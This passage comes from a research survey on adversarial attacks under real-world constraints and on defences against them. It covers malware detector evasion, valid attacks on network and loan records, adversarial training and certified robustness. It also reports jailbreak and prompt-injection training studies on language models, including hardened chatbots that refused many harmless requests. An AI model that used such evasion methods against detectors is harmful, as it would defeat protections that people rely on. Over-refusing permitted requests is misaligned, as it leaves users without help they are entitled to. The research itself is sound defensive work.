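The 100% success rate leaves out apps on which the program-analysis software failed. The third column gives the success rates when these apps count as failed attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues blame the failures on bugs in a research tool, which a determined attacker might fix. But the failures were more common against Sec-SVM, so its hardening may have made the attack somewhat harder in practice by requiring more edits.

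Evading Sec-SVM requires changing more than 50 of the 10,000 features on average, and evading DREBIN requires fewer. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, repeated the work on 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 and again found evasion practical, taking a few minutes per app on average. They replaced robustness to preprocessing with a constraint called "absent artifacts".

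These results apply to detectors that examine an app's code without running it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues consider that approach increasingly inadequate, and the detector they attack classifies reports of what a program did while running. Code that never runs would leave no trace in such a report, so adding it wouldn't affect that detector.

### Why a small norm mattered little

Sec-SVM's designers measured its strength by the number of features an attacker must change, an L0 distance. Suppose a detector gives an app a score of 2. If the attacker can find features with weights of −0.5, changing five of them brings the score below zero. If no weight can be larger than 0.04 in size, the attacker needs to change 51. Under a budget of 20 changes, which one earlier Android attack used, the detector with the larger weights fails and the one with limited weights looks secure.

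The budget of 20 doesn't reflect any real limit on a malware writer. Users don't compare an app's feature vector with an earlier version's, and adding a feature doesn't necessarily take extra work, since one added component can bring several features with it. Pierazzi and colleagues compared the altered apps on general measures of their code and contents. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded DREBIN, and most of the altered apps stayed within the range of ordinary harmless apps. The researchers conclude that measuring changes with norms overstated Sec-SVM's protection.

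A better defence would start from the transformations this attacker can make. An attacker who can only add features can't evade a detector whose score never falls when a feature is added. Pierazzi and colleagues note that a Windows detector of this kind raised many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average. They also point out that an attacker could instead add a little malicious code to a harmless app.

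### An impossible network record

An attack on network traffic records can break a rule that links several features. Suppose an intrusion detector uses the number of connections, the average bytes per connection and the total bytes. The total must equal the product of the other two. If the original record has 200 connections averaging 1,500 bytes, the total is 300,000 bytes, and an attack that changes only one of these three values breaks the rule.

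Let u, v and w be the percentage changes in connections, bytes per connection and total bytes. The attacker may change each by up to 10%, and the detector raises an alarm if

0.5 − 0.10u − 0.02v + 0.08w

is above zero. An attack that treats the three features as independent follows the sign of each weight. It raises the first two by 10% and lowers the total by 10%, which gives a score of −1.5. The resulting record has 220 connections of 1,650 bytes but a total of 270,000, when the product is 363,000. No traffic could produce it.

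Recalculating the total afterwards makes the record consistent but ruins the attack. The total is now 21% above the original, which exceeds the budget, and the score rises to 0.98. An experimenter who only filtered out impossible records would count this as a failed attack.

But a valid attack exists. For small changes, each 1% increase in bytes per connection also adds about 1% to the total, so its net effect on the score is −0.02 + 0.08 = 0.06. The attacker should therefore lower bytes per connection, even though its own weight of −0.02 means that raising it would lower the score if the total stayed fixed. With 220 connections of 1,350 bytes, the total is 297,000 and the score is −0.38. The record is consistent, every change is within 10%, and the detector raises no alarm.

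### Tables with fixed, linked and costly columns

The same problem arises in the tables that banks and insurers use. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network on several financial datasets and compared ways of applying the rules. One was to run unrestricted PGD and discard invalid records afterwards. Another was to repair each record after every step of the attack. A third was to repair records in the same way and also prevent the attack from changing columns the attacker doesn't control. A borrower can misstate an income, for example, but can't edit a credit bureau's file.

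One dataset, from the lender Lending Club, contains a formula that links four columns. For a loan L with a monthly interest rate r over t months, the instalment must be

L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,500, the instalment has to fall to $315.54, so the repair step recalculates it whenever the loan amount changes.

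The table gives the number of records that changed the network's classification and satisfied all the rules, averaged over three runs. The other two datasets contain online payments and simulated card payments.

| Dataset | Filtered afterwards | Repaired at each step | Repaired, with some columns fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
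| Sparkov (simulated payments) | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, the filtered result would suggest that the network was almost immune. Fixing some columns increased the number of valid successes. The attack changed the network's answer on about 2,830 records with or without fixed columns, but when no columns were fixed, it broke other rules in about a quarter of those records. Fixing the columns prevented these violations, and the network relied on the remaining columns heavily enough for the attack to change its answer just as often.

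For the online payments, fixing columns removed almost all the successes. Zeng and colleagues conclude that validity and the attacker's control over the data are separate questions, and that the danger depends on how far the columns an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on. (Their counts include every changed answer, so some may be corrections of the network's mistakes.)

Categorical columns need a different repair. A table often stores a card type as a one-hot vector with one column per brand, much as HotFlip represents characters. An unrestricted attack can produce a card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard. The benchmark repairs this by setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. However, its budget of 0.1 keeps the original brand's entry at 0.9 or above and every other entry at 0.1 or below, so the repair always restores the original brand. The successes on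 the online payments must therefore come from numerical columns, and the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who can use a different card.

Integer columns need rounding. The testing tool AURORA, which Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, rounds them and repairs categories in much the same way. It also gives less weight to attacks that move a record beyond a distance threshold. An attack counts as 0.55 of a success at 1.5 times the threshold and 0.1 at twice the threshold. As the paper describes it, the extra penalty for an invalid record applies only beyond the threshold, so an impossible record close to the original could still count in full. The validity checks it lists concern categories, so the impossible network record with 220 connections and 270,000 bytes would pass them.

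Researchers disagree about whether people would notice changes to a table. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) write that people can easily spot any change to a value, while Silva and colleagues say that small modifications can be hard for an analyst to detect. Whether an analyst notices a change probably depends on what they have for comparison. An analyst with both versions of a loan application will notice that an income has gone from $40,000 to $41,300, but one with only the second version has no reason to suspect it. *TabAttackBench* therefore measures several properties, including how many columns change and how unusual the new values are for the dataset.

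A norm also doesn't measure what a change costs. Suppose a fraudster must lower a score by 1. Each extra month of account history lowers it by 0.2 and costs $50, while each small genuine purchase lowers it by 0.05 and costs $2. Five months of history would take fewer edits than twenty purchases, but it would cost $250 instead of $40. Kulynych and colleagues' graph of priced edits can represent this choice, and *CaFA* (2025) presents an attack on tables that takes cost into account. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their budget, a tenth of a standard deviation for each numerical column, is a stress test and doesn't measure an attacker's costs.

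Gradient attacks have trouble with rules that have no useful derivative. TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* reports on experiments at the University of Luxembourg with credit approval, network traffic, malware and phishing addresses. PGD with the rules included in its loss had limited success, while a genetic search succeeded 100% of the time in some cases. When the researchers added features with rules that defeat gradients, the PGD attack almost stopped working. The genetic search recovered its success rate when it ran for ten times as many generations, so most of the apparent protection came from misleading gradients like those Athalye and colleagues had found in image defences.

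Many studies still leave out some of these constraints. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 considered which columns an attacker can change and 38 considered the type, range or encoding of values. Only 13 considered both of these and the relationships between columns.

### Objects in front of a camera

A printed pattern or a sticker is a continuous change, since its colours can vary smoothly and the attacker can use gradients to design it. The difficulty is making it work after printing, because a printer can't reproduce every colour and the camera may record the object from another angle, in different light or from farther away. The attacker can't adjust the pattern for each photograph.

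Very fine patterns are especially fragile. Suppose an attack alternately raises and lowers pixels by 8 levels in a chequerboard pattern. If the camera moves back until each block of 2 × 2 pixels becomes a single pixel, the changes cancel out. A chequerboard of 4 × 4 pixel patches would still shift the merged pixels by 8 levels. Physical attacks therefore tend to need coarser patterns, and often stronger ones, than attacks on image files.

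The usual solution is to design one change that works on average over many conditions:

maximise the average of L(c(x + δ), y) over random conditions c.

Here c stands for a simulated combination of printing, angle, lighting, distance and camera. At each step, the attacker averages the gradient over several random values of c, as Athalye and colleagues did against defences that add randomness.

A good average doesn't guarantee that the attack works under most conditions. The table shows the correct label's lead over the others for two hypothetical patterns. A negative value means the attack succeeds.

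| Pattern | From the front | From the side | In shade | From farther away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.70 |
| B | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.25 |

Pattern A has the better average for the attacker but works only from the front, while pattern B works in all four conditions. The attacker can correct for this by ignoring any lead below −0.5, which raises A's average to about 0.18 and leaves B's at −0.25. Researchers testing such an attack need to report how often it succeeds in each condition, because the average loss can hide failures like A's.

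Pierazzi and colleagues also use the four constraints to describe an attack on face recognition in which a person wears printed eyeglass frames. The attacker can use only colours that a printer can produce, and the pattern has to keep working as the head turns. The wearer must remain recognisable to other people, which rules out a mask. Smooth changes of colour make the frames look like ordinary glasses. Pierazzi and colleagues list no side-effect features, since changing one part of the pattern doesn't force a change in another. They record the attack as not robust to lighting or camera distance, although its designers discussed both.

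They report a similar gap for sound. An attack on a speech-recognition system survived added noise and MP3 compression but wasn't robust to being played through the air.

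## Whether training against one kind of change protects against the other

Defenders usually make a classifier resist attacks by training it on attacked inputs. Changing a list of numbers by following a gradient usually takes much less computing than editing sentences or programs, so defenders would save a lot of computing if training on the first kind of attack also protected against the second. In published experiments, the protection ranges from complete to none.

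### One objective, different perturbation sets

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst altered version of each example:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in S(x).

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the earlier sections, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice, the defender attacks the current model on a small batch of examples, adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the altered inputs correctly, and repeats this on the next batch. Mądry and colleagues trained their resistant CIFAR-10 network this way.

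The training objective is the same for continuous and discrete changes. Only the perturbation set S(x) differs, so the defender has to run a different search for each.

If the set of perturbations used in training includes everything a real attacker can do, a classifier that resists the whole set also resists the attacker, because the highest loss in part of a set can't exceed the highest loss in all of it. If some of the attacker's options lie outside the set, training may still help against them but isn't guaranteed to.

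A linear classifier shows how the two kinds of training can pull in opposite directions. A small shift of every input exploits all the weights together, while a few full-range changes exploit only the largest ones. Take two classifiers that both give an image a score of 1, and assume that every input has room to move:

| Classifier | Score after a shift of 0.1 in every input | Score after ten full-range changes |
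|---|---|---|
| 1,200 weights of size 0.01 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 20 weights of size 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

Training against the small shift favours the second classifier, and training against full-range changes favours the first. A larger L∞ ball doesn't solve the problem, because a single full-range change has an L∞ size of 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. An L1 ball of radius 10 would be better here, since it includes every set of ten full-range changes but not every image.

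### What the inner search costs

The main study of whether cheap attacks can replace expensive ones in training is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They put the cost of adversarial training at 8 to 10 times that of ordinary training, even with a fast attack. They also measured how long different attacks take to produce one example:

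| Domain | Cheap attack | Realistic attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Character edits, 0.15 s | TextFooler, 0.7 s | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD, 0.12 s | FENCE, 0.95 s | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | PGD, 0.002 s | AIMED, 45.3 s | 22,650 |

At these speeds, 1,500 malware examples take about 3 seconds with PGD and 19 hours with AIMED. Realistic attacks also take more work to set up. Someone has to write down the rules for valid records, and anyone who alters real malware needs an isolated machine to run it on.

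Some defenders reduce the computation needed by generating fewer attacks. In adversarial retraining, they attack the training set once and train the model again on both the original and altered examples. In adversarial fine-tuning, they begin with ordinary training and use attacked inputs only in the later passes through the data.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also saved time by editing the detector's reports of program behaviour directly, using only changes that an attacker could cause by altering the program. A defender can train on the features that a working program would have without building the program itself. Training took about 45 hours. They estimate that it would have taken about seven years on their equipment if they had to alter a real program and run it for 150 seconds at every attempt. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attack's success rate fell from nearly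 100% to nearly zero.

### Character edits and word swaps

In each of three domains, covering seven datasets in total, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained some models on an attack that takes little compute and others on a realistic attack, using the same number of adversarial examples. They then tested all the models against realistic attacks.

For text, the cheap attack was DeepWordBug, which finds the most influential words and changes characters in them. It might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", while TextFooler might change "poorly" to "faintly". The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It had one ordinary pass through the data and then four passes on adversarial examples. The tests used TextFooler and PWWS, another attack that replaces words with synonyms. The table shows accuracy under attack:

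| Dataset | Test attack | No adversarial training | Trained on character edits | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Tweet Offensive | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
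| AG News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on character edits helped in every case, but less than training on TextFooler. Training on TextFooler also improved accuracy under PWWS, and on two of the three datasets it did so by more than under TextFooler itself. The best film-review model still classified fewer than 20% of texts correctly under TextFooler, compared with about 80% of unaltered texts.

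When the researchers extended the training on character edits from 5 passes to 20, accuracy under attack fluctuated but never reached the level of the models trained on TextFooler.

To check which attack was realistic, Dyrmishi and colleagues corrected the spelling of the adversarial examples with a proofreading service. This filtered out 87.4% of the successful character-edit examples, but only 7.31% of the successful TextFooler examples. They conclude that the character edits are unrealistic. The check shows that the edits are easy to remove, but anyone can still send text containing "pKorly", and it will reach the classifier unless something corrects it first.

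Both attacks are discrete and produce text that a person can send, so "realistic" and "discrete" are different properties. This part of the study shows that training on one kind of discrete edit can give only weak protection against another. It does not directly test training on continuous changes.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the partial protection by comparing how character edits and TextFooler change the vectors from the classifier's last layer. The two attacks moved these vectors in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 for film reviews and 0.92 for tweets. To compare the size of the changes, they use a ratio they call aggressiveness, which is the distance an attack moves an example divided by the distance to the nearest genuine example of the target class that the model classifies correctly. On film reviews, this ratio was also similar, at 0.90 for character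 edits and 0.84 for TextFooler.

They attribute the remaining gap to the greater variety of TextFooler's examples. For positive film reviews, their measure of spread was 72% higher for TextFooler than for character edits. But that measure adds up the distances from each example to the group's centre, so it also rises with the number of examples. If TextFooler produced more successful examples, some of the difference may come from that.

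### Network traffic and malware

The experiment on botnets (networks of hijacked computers) compared two attacks that follow the gradient to change numerical features. PGD changed the features freely, whereas FENCE recalculated the related features whenever it changed one, so that the traffic record stayed consistent. None of the PGD examples met the domain's constraints, and all the FENCE examples did.

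On the Neris dataset, the original detector recognised none of the botnet records that FENCE had altered. After training on PGD examples, it recognised all of them, and training on FENCE examples gave the same result. Accuracy also rose to 100% after either kind of training on Rbot, from 84.85%, and on Virut, from 70.84%. (The paper's discussion gives a slightly lower figure of 99.7%.)

Neris is the most informative of the three datasets. A detector can easily score well on altered botnet records if it also labels much of the normal traffic as botnet traffic. On Rbot, the original detector ranked a botnet record above a normal one only about 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. On Neris, the figure was over 97% both before and after PGD training, so the detector didn't gain its robustness by mislabelling normal traffic. However, the reported accuracy is for FENCE alone, and an attack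 that needs no gradient might find examples that FENCE missed.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the success to the similarity of the attacks. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes was between 0.88 and 0.97, and both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Their claim that the attacks are similarly aggressive is less convincing, because the scores on Neris were 0.12 for PGD and 0.49 for FENCE, which means FENCE moved its examples about four times as far.

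The perturbation sets probably explain more. Both attacks had the same L2 budget of 12 in training, but FENCE also had to satisfy the traffic constraints, so every record that FENCE could produce was also available to PGD. Training against PGD's larger set covered FENCE's smaller one, even though PGD's examples could not occur in real traffic.

For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, a genetic search that edits program files and runs them to check that they still work. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared AIMED with PGD and with two versions of MoEvA2, a genetic search that changes the features directly. One version had to follow rules about valid feature values, and the other didn't. They retrained the detector on examples made from the same 1,500 malicious programs:

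| Training examples | Share that met the feature rules | Accuracy on AIMED's programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.24% |

Only training on AIMED examples helped. Increasing the number of easily generated examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no visible difference. Following the feature rules didn't help either, since a set of features may satisfy the rules even if no working program has it. PGD was also at a disadvantage because a random forest has no gradient, so the researchers had to run the attack on a substitute neural network. The missing gradient can't fully explain the results, though, because the genetic searches don't need one and also failed.

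The researchers explain this by noting that the attacks that need less computation, PGD and MoEvA2, made much smaller changes than AIMED, and in different directions. Their average aggressiveness was 0.01 or 0.02, compared with 42.26 for AIMED, and their changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.39 to AIMED's. PGD altered almost every feature slightly and MoEvA2 mainly altered counts of byte values, while AIMED also changed many features that record which system functions a program imports.

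AIMED's average of 42.26 may depend on a few extreme cases. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, but 629.34 is impossible for 1,500 positive numbers with an average of 0.02. The two values look swapped. If so, AIMED moved some programs extremely far, and a typical program may have moved much less than the average.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help in small numbers, they never will. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the evidence for it comes from two domains and modest increases in the number of examples. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, who cite the study, go further and argue that defenders should train on every feasible change and no others. The botnet results count against excluding infeasible changes. PGD's impossible records protected the detector as well as FENCE's valid ones did, and reduced its ordinary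 performance less. On Virut, the detector ranked botnet records correctly 80% of the time before adversarial training, 79% after PGD training and 72% after FENCE training.

### From shifted embeddings to whole edits

Kuleshov and colleagues tested more directly whether continuous training protects against discrete attacks. They trained their LSTM gene classifier with small changes to the embeddings of its input symbols, then attacked it with the same codon replacements as before. Its accuracy under attack was 33.9%, compared with 8.9% for the ordinary LSTM. Accuracy on unaltered genes hardly changed, from 94.6% to 94.7%.

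Training on small embedding changes can help against symbol replacements even when no other symbol lies inside the norm ball. It makes the classifier's output change more slowly around each training example, so a whole replacement may also have less effect. This protection isn't reliable, because the output can still change sharply outside the ball. The hardened classifier still misclassified about two thirds of the attacked genes. Kuleshov and colleagues report no model trained on the codon replacements themselves, so it is unclear how much more protection discrete training would have given.

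Tamber and colleagues made that comparison. Their embedding training took one PGD step within an L2 ball. The table covers a model that ranks search results. For the first two attacks, it gives the average number of steps needed to push an irrelevant passage to the top, counting failures as 512, so higher is better. For the third, it gives the share of attempts in which inserting an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score, so lower is better.

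| Training | Simple character and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Embedding changes | 168 | 76 | 20.1% |
| Simple character and word edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 202 | 178 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| All four combined | 273 | 151 | 0.3% |

Training on perturbed embeddings gave some protection against edits, but less than training on either kind of edit. Neither approach protected much against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text made the ranking model slightly easier to fool with edits.

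How the training methods compared depended on the model. For a model that retrieves passages from a large collection, embedding training increased the number of simple edits an attack needed from 63 to 80, while training on token swaps increased it only to 66, so continuous training protected better against this discrete attack than training on a different discrete attack did. The combined training was usually the strongest overall, and it didn't reduce the ranking model's performance on ordinary searches.

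### Language models that generate text

Experiments on chatbots are only indirect evidence about classifiers, but they are useful because researchers have trained the same model on several kinds of attack. The attacker alters a prompt to get a harmful answer that the model should refuse to give, and adversarial training makes safe answers to altered prompts more likely and harmful ones less likely.

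Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, compared versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Some had trained on optimised strings of tokens, some on shifted embeddings and some on paraphrased requests. MixAT itself combines paraphrases with embedding changes. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a prompt x, its perturbation set contains

x′ + δ, for every x′ in R(x) and every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

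The norm balls surround the paraphrases instead of the original prompt. In practice, half of the training batches use paraphrases and half use the original prompts, with embedding changes added to both. A simpler version uses both kinds of change but never applies them to the same prompt.

The researchers tested each model on 40 harmful requests, using several attacks. The table shows the share of these requests for which paraphrases, optimised tokens, or at least one of the attacks succeeded. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

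| Training | Paraphrases | Optimised tokens | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Optimised tokens | 65.0% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embedding changes | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases and embedding changes, separately | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
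| MixAT | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Models trained on only one kind of change remained vulnerable to some discrete attacks. Those trained on optimised tokens or on paraphrases resisted that attack but not the other. Training on embedding perturbations worked well against optimised tokens but less well against paraphrases. Mixed training gave much better protection against the attacks as a whole.

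The test used only 40 requests, so small differences mean little. MixAT's 15% is six requests, and the simpler combination's 22.5% is nine. The paper's text also gives MixAT's figure as 12.5%, or five requests. The gap between MixAT and the single-attack models is much larger, at least 22 requests.

Part of the improvement may come from the models refusing more often. The MixAT version of Zephyr-7B refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. On Llama 3 8B, MixAT cut the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 90% to 25%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 98% to 40%.

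Dékány and colleagues estimate that mixed training also cost less, at about $11 for Zephyr-7B, compared with $20 for embedding training alone, which ran for more steps, and $192 for training on optimised tokens. Adding a small share of optimised tokens to the mixture reduced the success rate of the combined attacks to 7.5%, but raised the cost to about $80. Generating all the training attacks in advance on the original model, rather than updating them as the model changed, raised the success rate from 12.5% to 25%.

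Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. They wanted to avoid discrete searches during training because the fastest gradient-based ones take about a minute of GPU time per example, or about 13 days on one GPU for their 19,157 training examples.

They first tried continuous training on Llama 3.1 8B, adding ten adjustable vectors to each injected instruction and optimising them for five or ten steps. They tested three placements for the vectors (at random points, between sentences, or at the end), which made six configurations. Attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on fixed text templates. Ten steps gave lower attack success rates than five but could damage the model's other abilities. With the vectors between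 sentences, going from five steps to ten lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 45.2% to 25.9%.

The embedding-trained models therefore did no better than the one trained on fixed text. But this test also used only fixed templates, so it is a poor guide to security against an attacker who adapts. Against three attacks that revise their wording in response to the model, the model trained on fixed text failed in 84.6% to 95.1% of cases. Chen and colleagues don't report how the embedding-trained models did against these attacks.

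They then trained the model on text that another language model had rewritten repeatedly, with up to 240 attempts per example. Because many searches ran at once, training took 18 hours on 16 processors. With the same loss function as before, the three adaptive attacks, which differed from the one used in training, succeeded in 23.5% to 31.9% of cases. With the paper's new loss function, the attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 12.3%.

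## What a robustness guarantee covers under each kind of change

The attack success rates reported for adversarially trained models hold only for the attacks that researchers ran, and a stronger attack might succeed more often. A certificate proves that no input in a stated perturbation set changes the classifier's answer, so it holds against any attack limited to that set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a certificate.

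Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 400 of 1,000 images, and a certification method proves the classifier robust on 450 of the others. The true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, because the remaining 150 images may or may not have adversarial examples.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model small enough to check exactly. They tried all 256 corners of the perturbation set to see whether shifting the embeddings could change which token one part of the model weighted most heavily. Their certificates agreed with this check in all 24 cases. A search that combined PGD with random sampling wrongly labeled one case as stable.

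Exact methods always determine whether an adversarial example exists, but they are slow. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, knew of none that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods can handle larger networks but sometimes fail to certify an input that is safe.

### Gaussian noise and the L2 ball

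Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The robustness certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change with an L2 size below

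R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the original classifier that would do worst, given these probabilities. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the attacker's change δ. After the change, its probability of giving the original label is

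Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, this probability is 0.61 for a change of size 0.5. It falls to one half at 0.64 and to 0.45 at 0.7. A real network may do better, but the two probabilities alone can't justify a radius larger than 0.64.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies. They use a lower limit for pA and set pB to 1 − pA, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is too large. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the largest radius is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. With 100 copies and the same σ, it would be 0.75.

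Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, because 100 copies were enough. With 100 copies, the classifier returned no label for 12% of photographs, and an attacker could raise that share.

Cohen and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet photographs and chose the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
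|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These are early results, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to current models. Stronger noise allows larger certified radii but makes the photographs harder to classify, and this trade-off applies more generally.

A certificate for a continuous ball also covers every 8-bit image inside it, so it still holds when the attacker is limited to 8-bit images. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph with inputs scaled to [0, 1], an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one of the 150,528 input values by 127 levels, or about 16,000 of them by one level each.

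### Keeping a few words at random

Gaussian noise can't be added to words, but a smoothed classifier can label random samples of a text instead. For example, it might keep 10 of a text's 100 words, chosen at random, and label what is left. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

If an attacker replaces 3 of the 100 words, the probability that at least one of them enters the sample is

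1 − (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.27.

In the other 73% of cases, the sample is the same as it would have been without the attack, so its label is the same too. At worst, every sample that contains a changed word switches from the original label to another one. If the original label had a probability of 0.9, it still has at least 0.9 − 0.27 = 0.63:

| Words changed | Chance that at least one enters the sample | Lowest possible probability of the original label |
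|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The certificate covers any 4 replacements but not 5, because the original label might then no longer have a majority.

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument but replaces the hidden words with a mask symbol instead of removing them. The method certified more than half of AG News stories against any change to five words, and more than half of a set of film-review sentences against any change to two.

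Their formula also multiplies the estimated damage by β, the probability that a sample of the original text gets the original label when it includes at least one of the attacked positions. If β is 0.8 in the 100-word example, the certificate covers 6 words instead of 4. But β depends on which words the attacker changes, so a proof must either use the highest β over all possible choices or set β to 1, as in the table, which is always safe.

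### Insertions, deletions and text length

Masking keeps every word in its place, so the certificate covers replacements only. Deleting the hidden words closes the gaps, so the certificate can also cover edits that change the text's length. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this mechanism for sequences, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applied it to the tokens of a text.

Suppose the smoothing step deletes each word independently with probability 0.9, and the original label again has a probability of 0.9. If an attacker inserts r words, all of them are deleted with probability 0.9ʳ, which leaves a random sample of the original text. The original label therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.9ʳ. This bound is 0.53 for five insertions and 0.48 for six, so the certificate covers up to five insertions, where the bound is still above 0.5.

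An attacker who deletes words does less damage, because the smoothing step would probably have deleted them anyway. In this example, the formula in *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of 15 deletions. A replacement is the most harmful edit because it removes one word and inserts another, and its limit is 4. The certificate for any mixture of edits therefore also covers at most 4.

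Huang and colleagues adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text. If 23 words are enough to classify a 230-word review, they are often enough for a 460-word one, so the rate can rise from 90% to 95%. This makes the proof harder, because an attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate. The table shows their results with a minimum rate of 90%:

| Task | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Average number of certified edits |
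|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | 98.02% | 97.73% | 6.25 |
| Detection of unreliable news | 99.16% | 97.88% | 5.65 |
| Film reviews, two classes | 93.48% | 87.99% | 2.86 |
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 69.25% | 56.98% | 0.99 |

The perturbation set contains every text within the certified number of word insertions, deletions and replacements, and misclassified texts are assigned a certified number of 0. The spam detector's certified accuracy was about 50% for sets of at least 6 × 10³⁸ altered messages. For the Yelp classifier, at least half of the reviews had no certificate for even one edit. Spam is probably easier to classify after heavy deletion because many of its words indicate the same label, while the difference between three and four stars may depend on a single phrase.

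Raising the deletion rate lets the guarantee cover more edits but reduces ordinary accuracy. On film reviews, raising the minimum rate from 50% to 95% increased the average number of edits covered from 0.34 to 4.26, while accuracy fell from 94.64% to 85.25%.

Huang and colleagues also report that a tuned version of their method enlarged the typical certified set by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. Each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million, so 30 orders of magnitude amounts to about five more edits. Their certificates took a few seconds per text to compute and hold with 95% confidence, compared with 99.9% for those of Cohen and colleagues.

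### Smoothing over synonyms and graph edges

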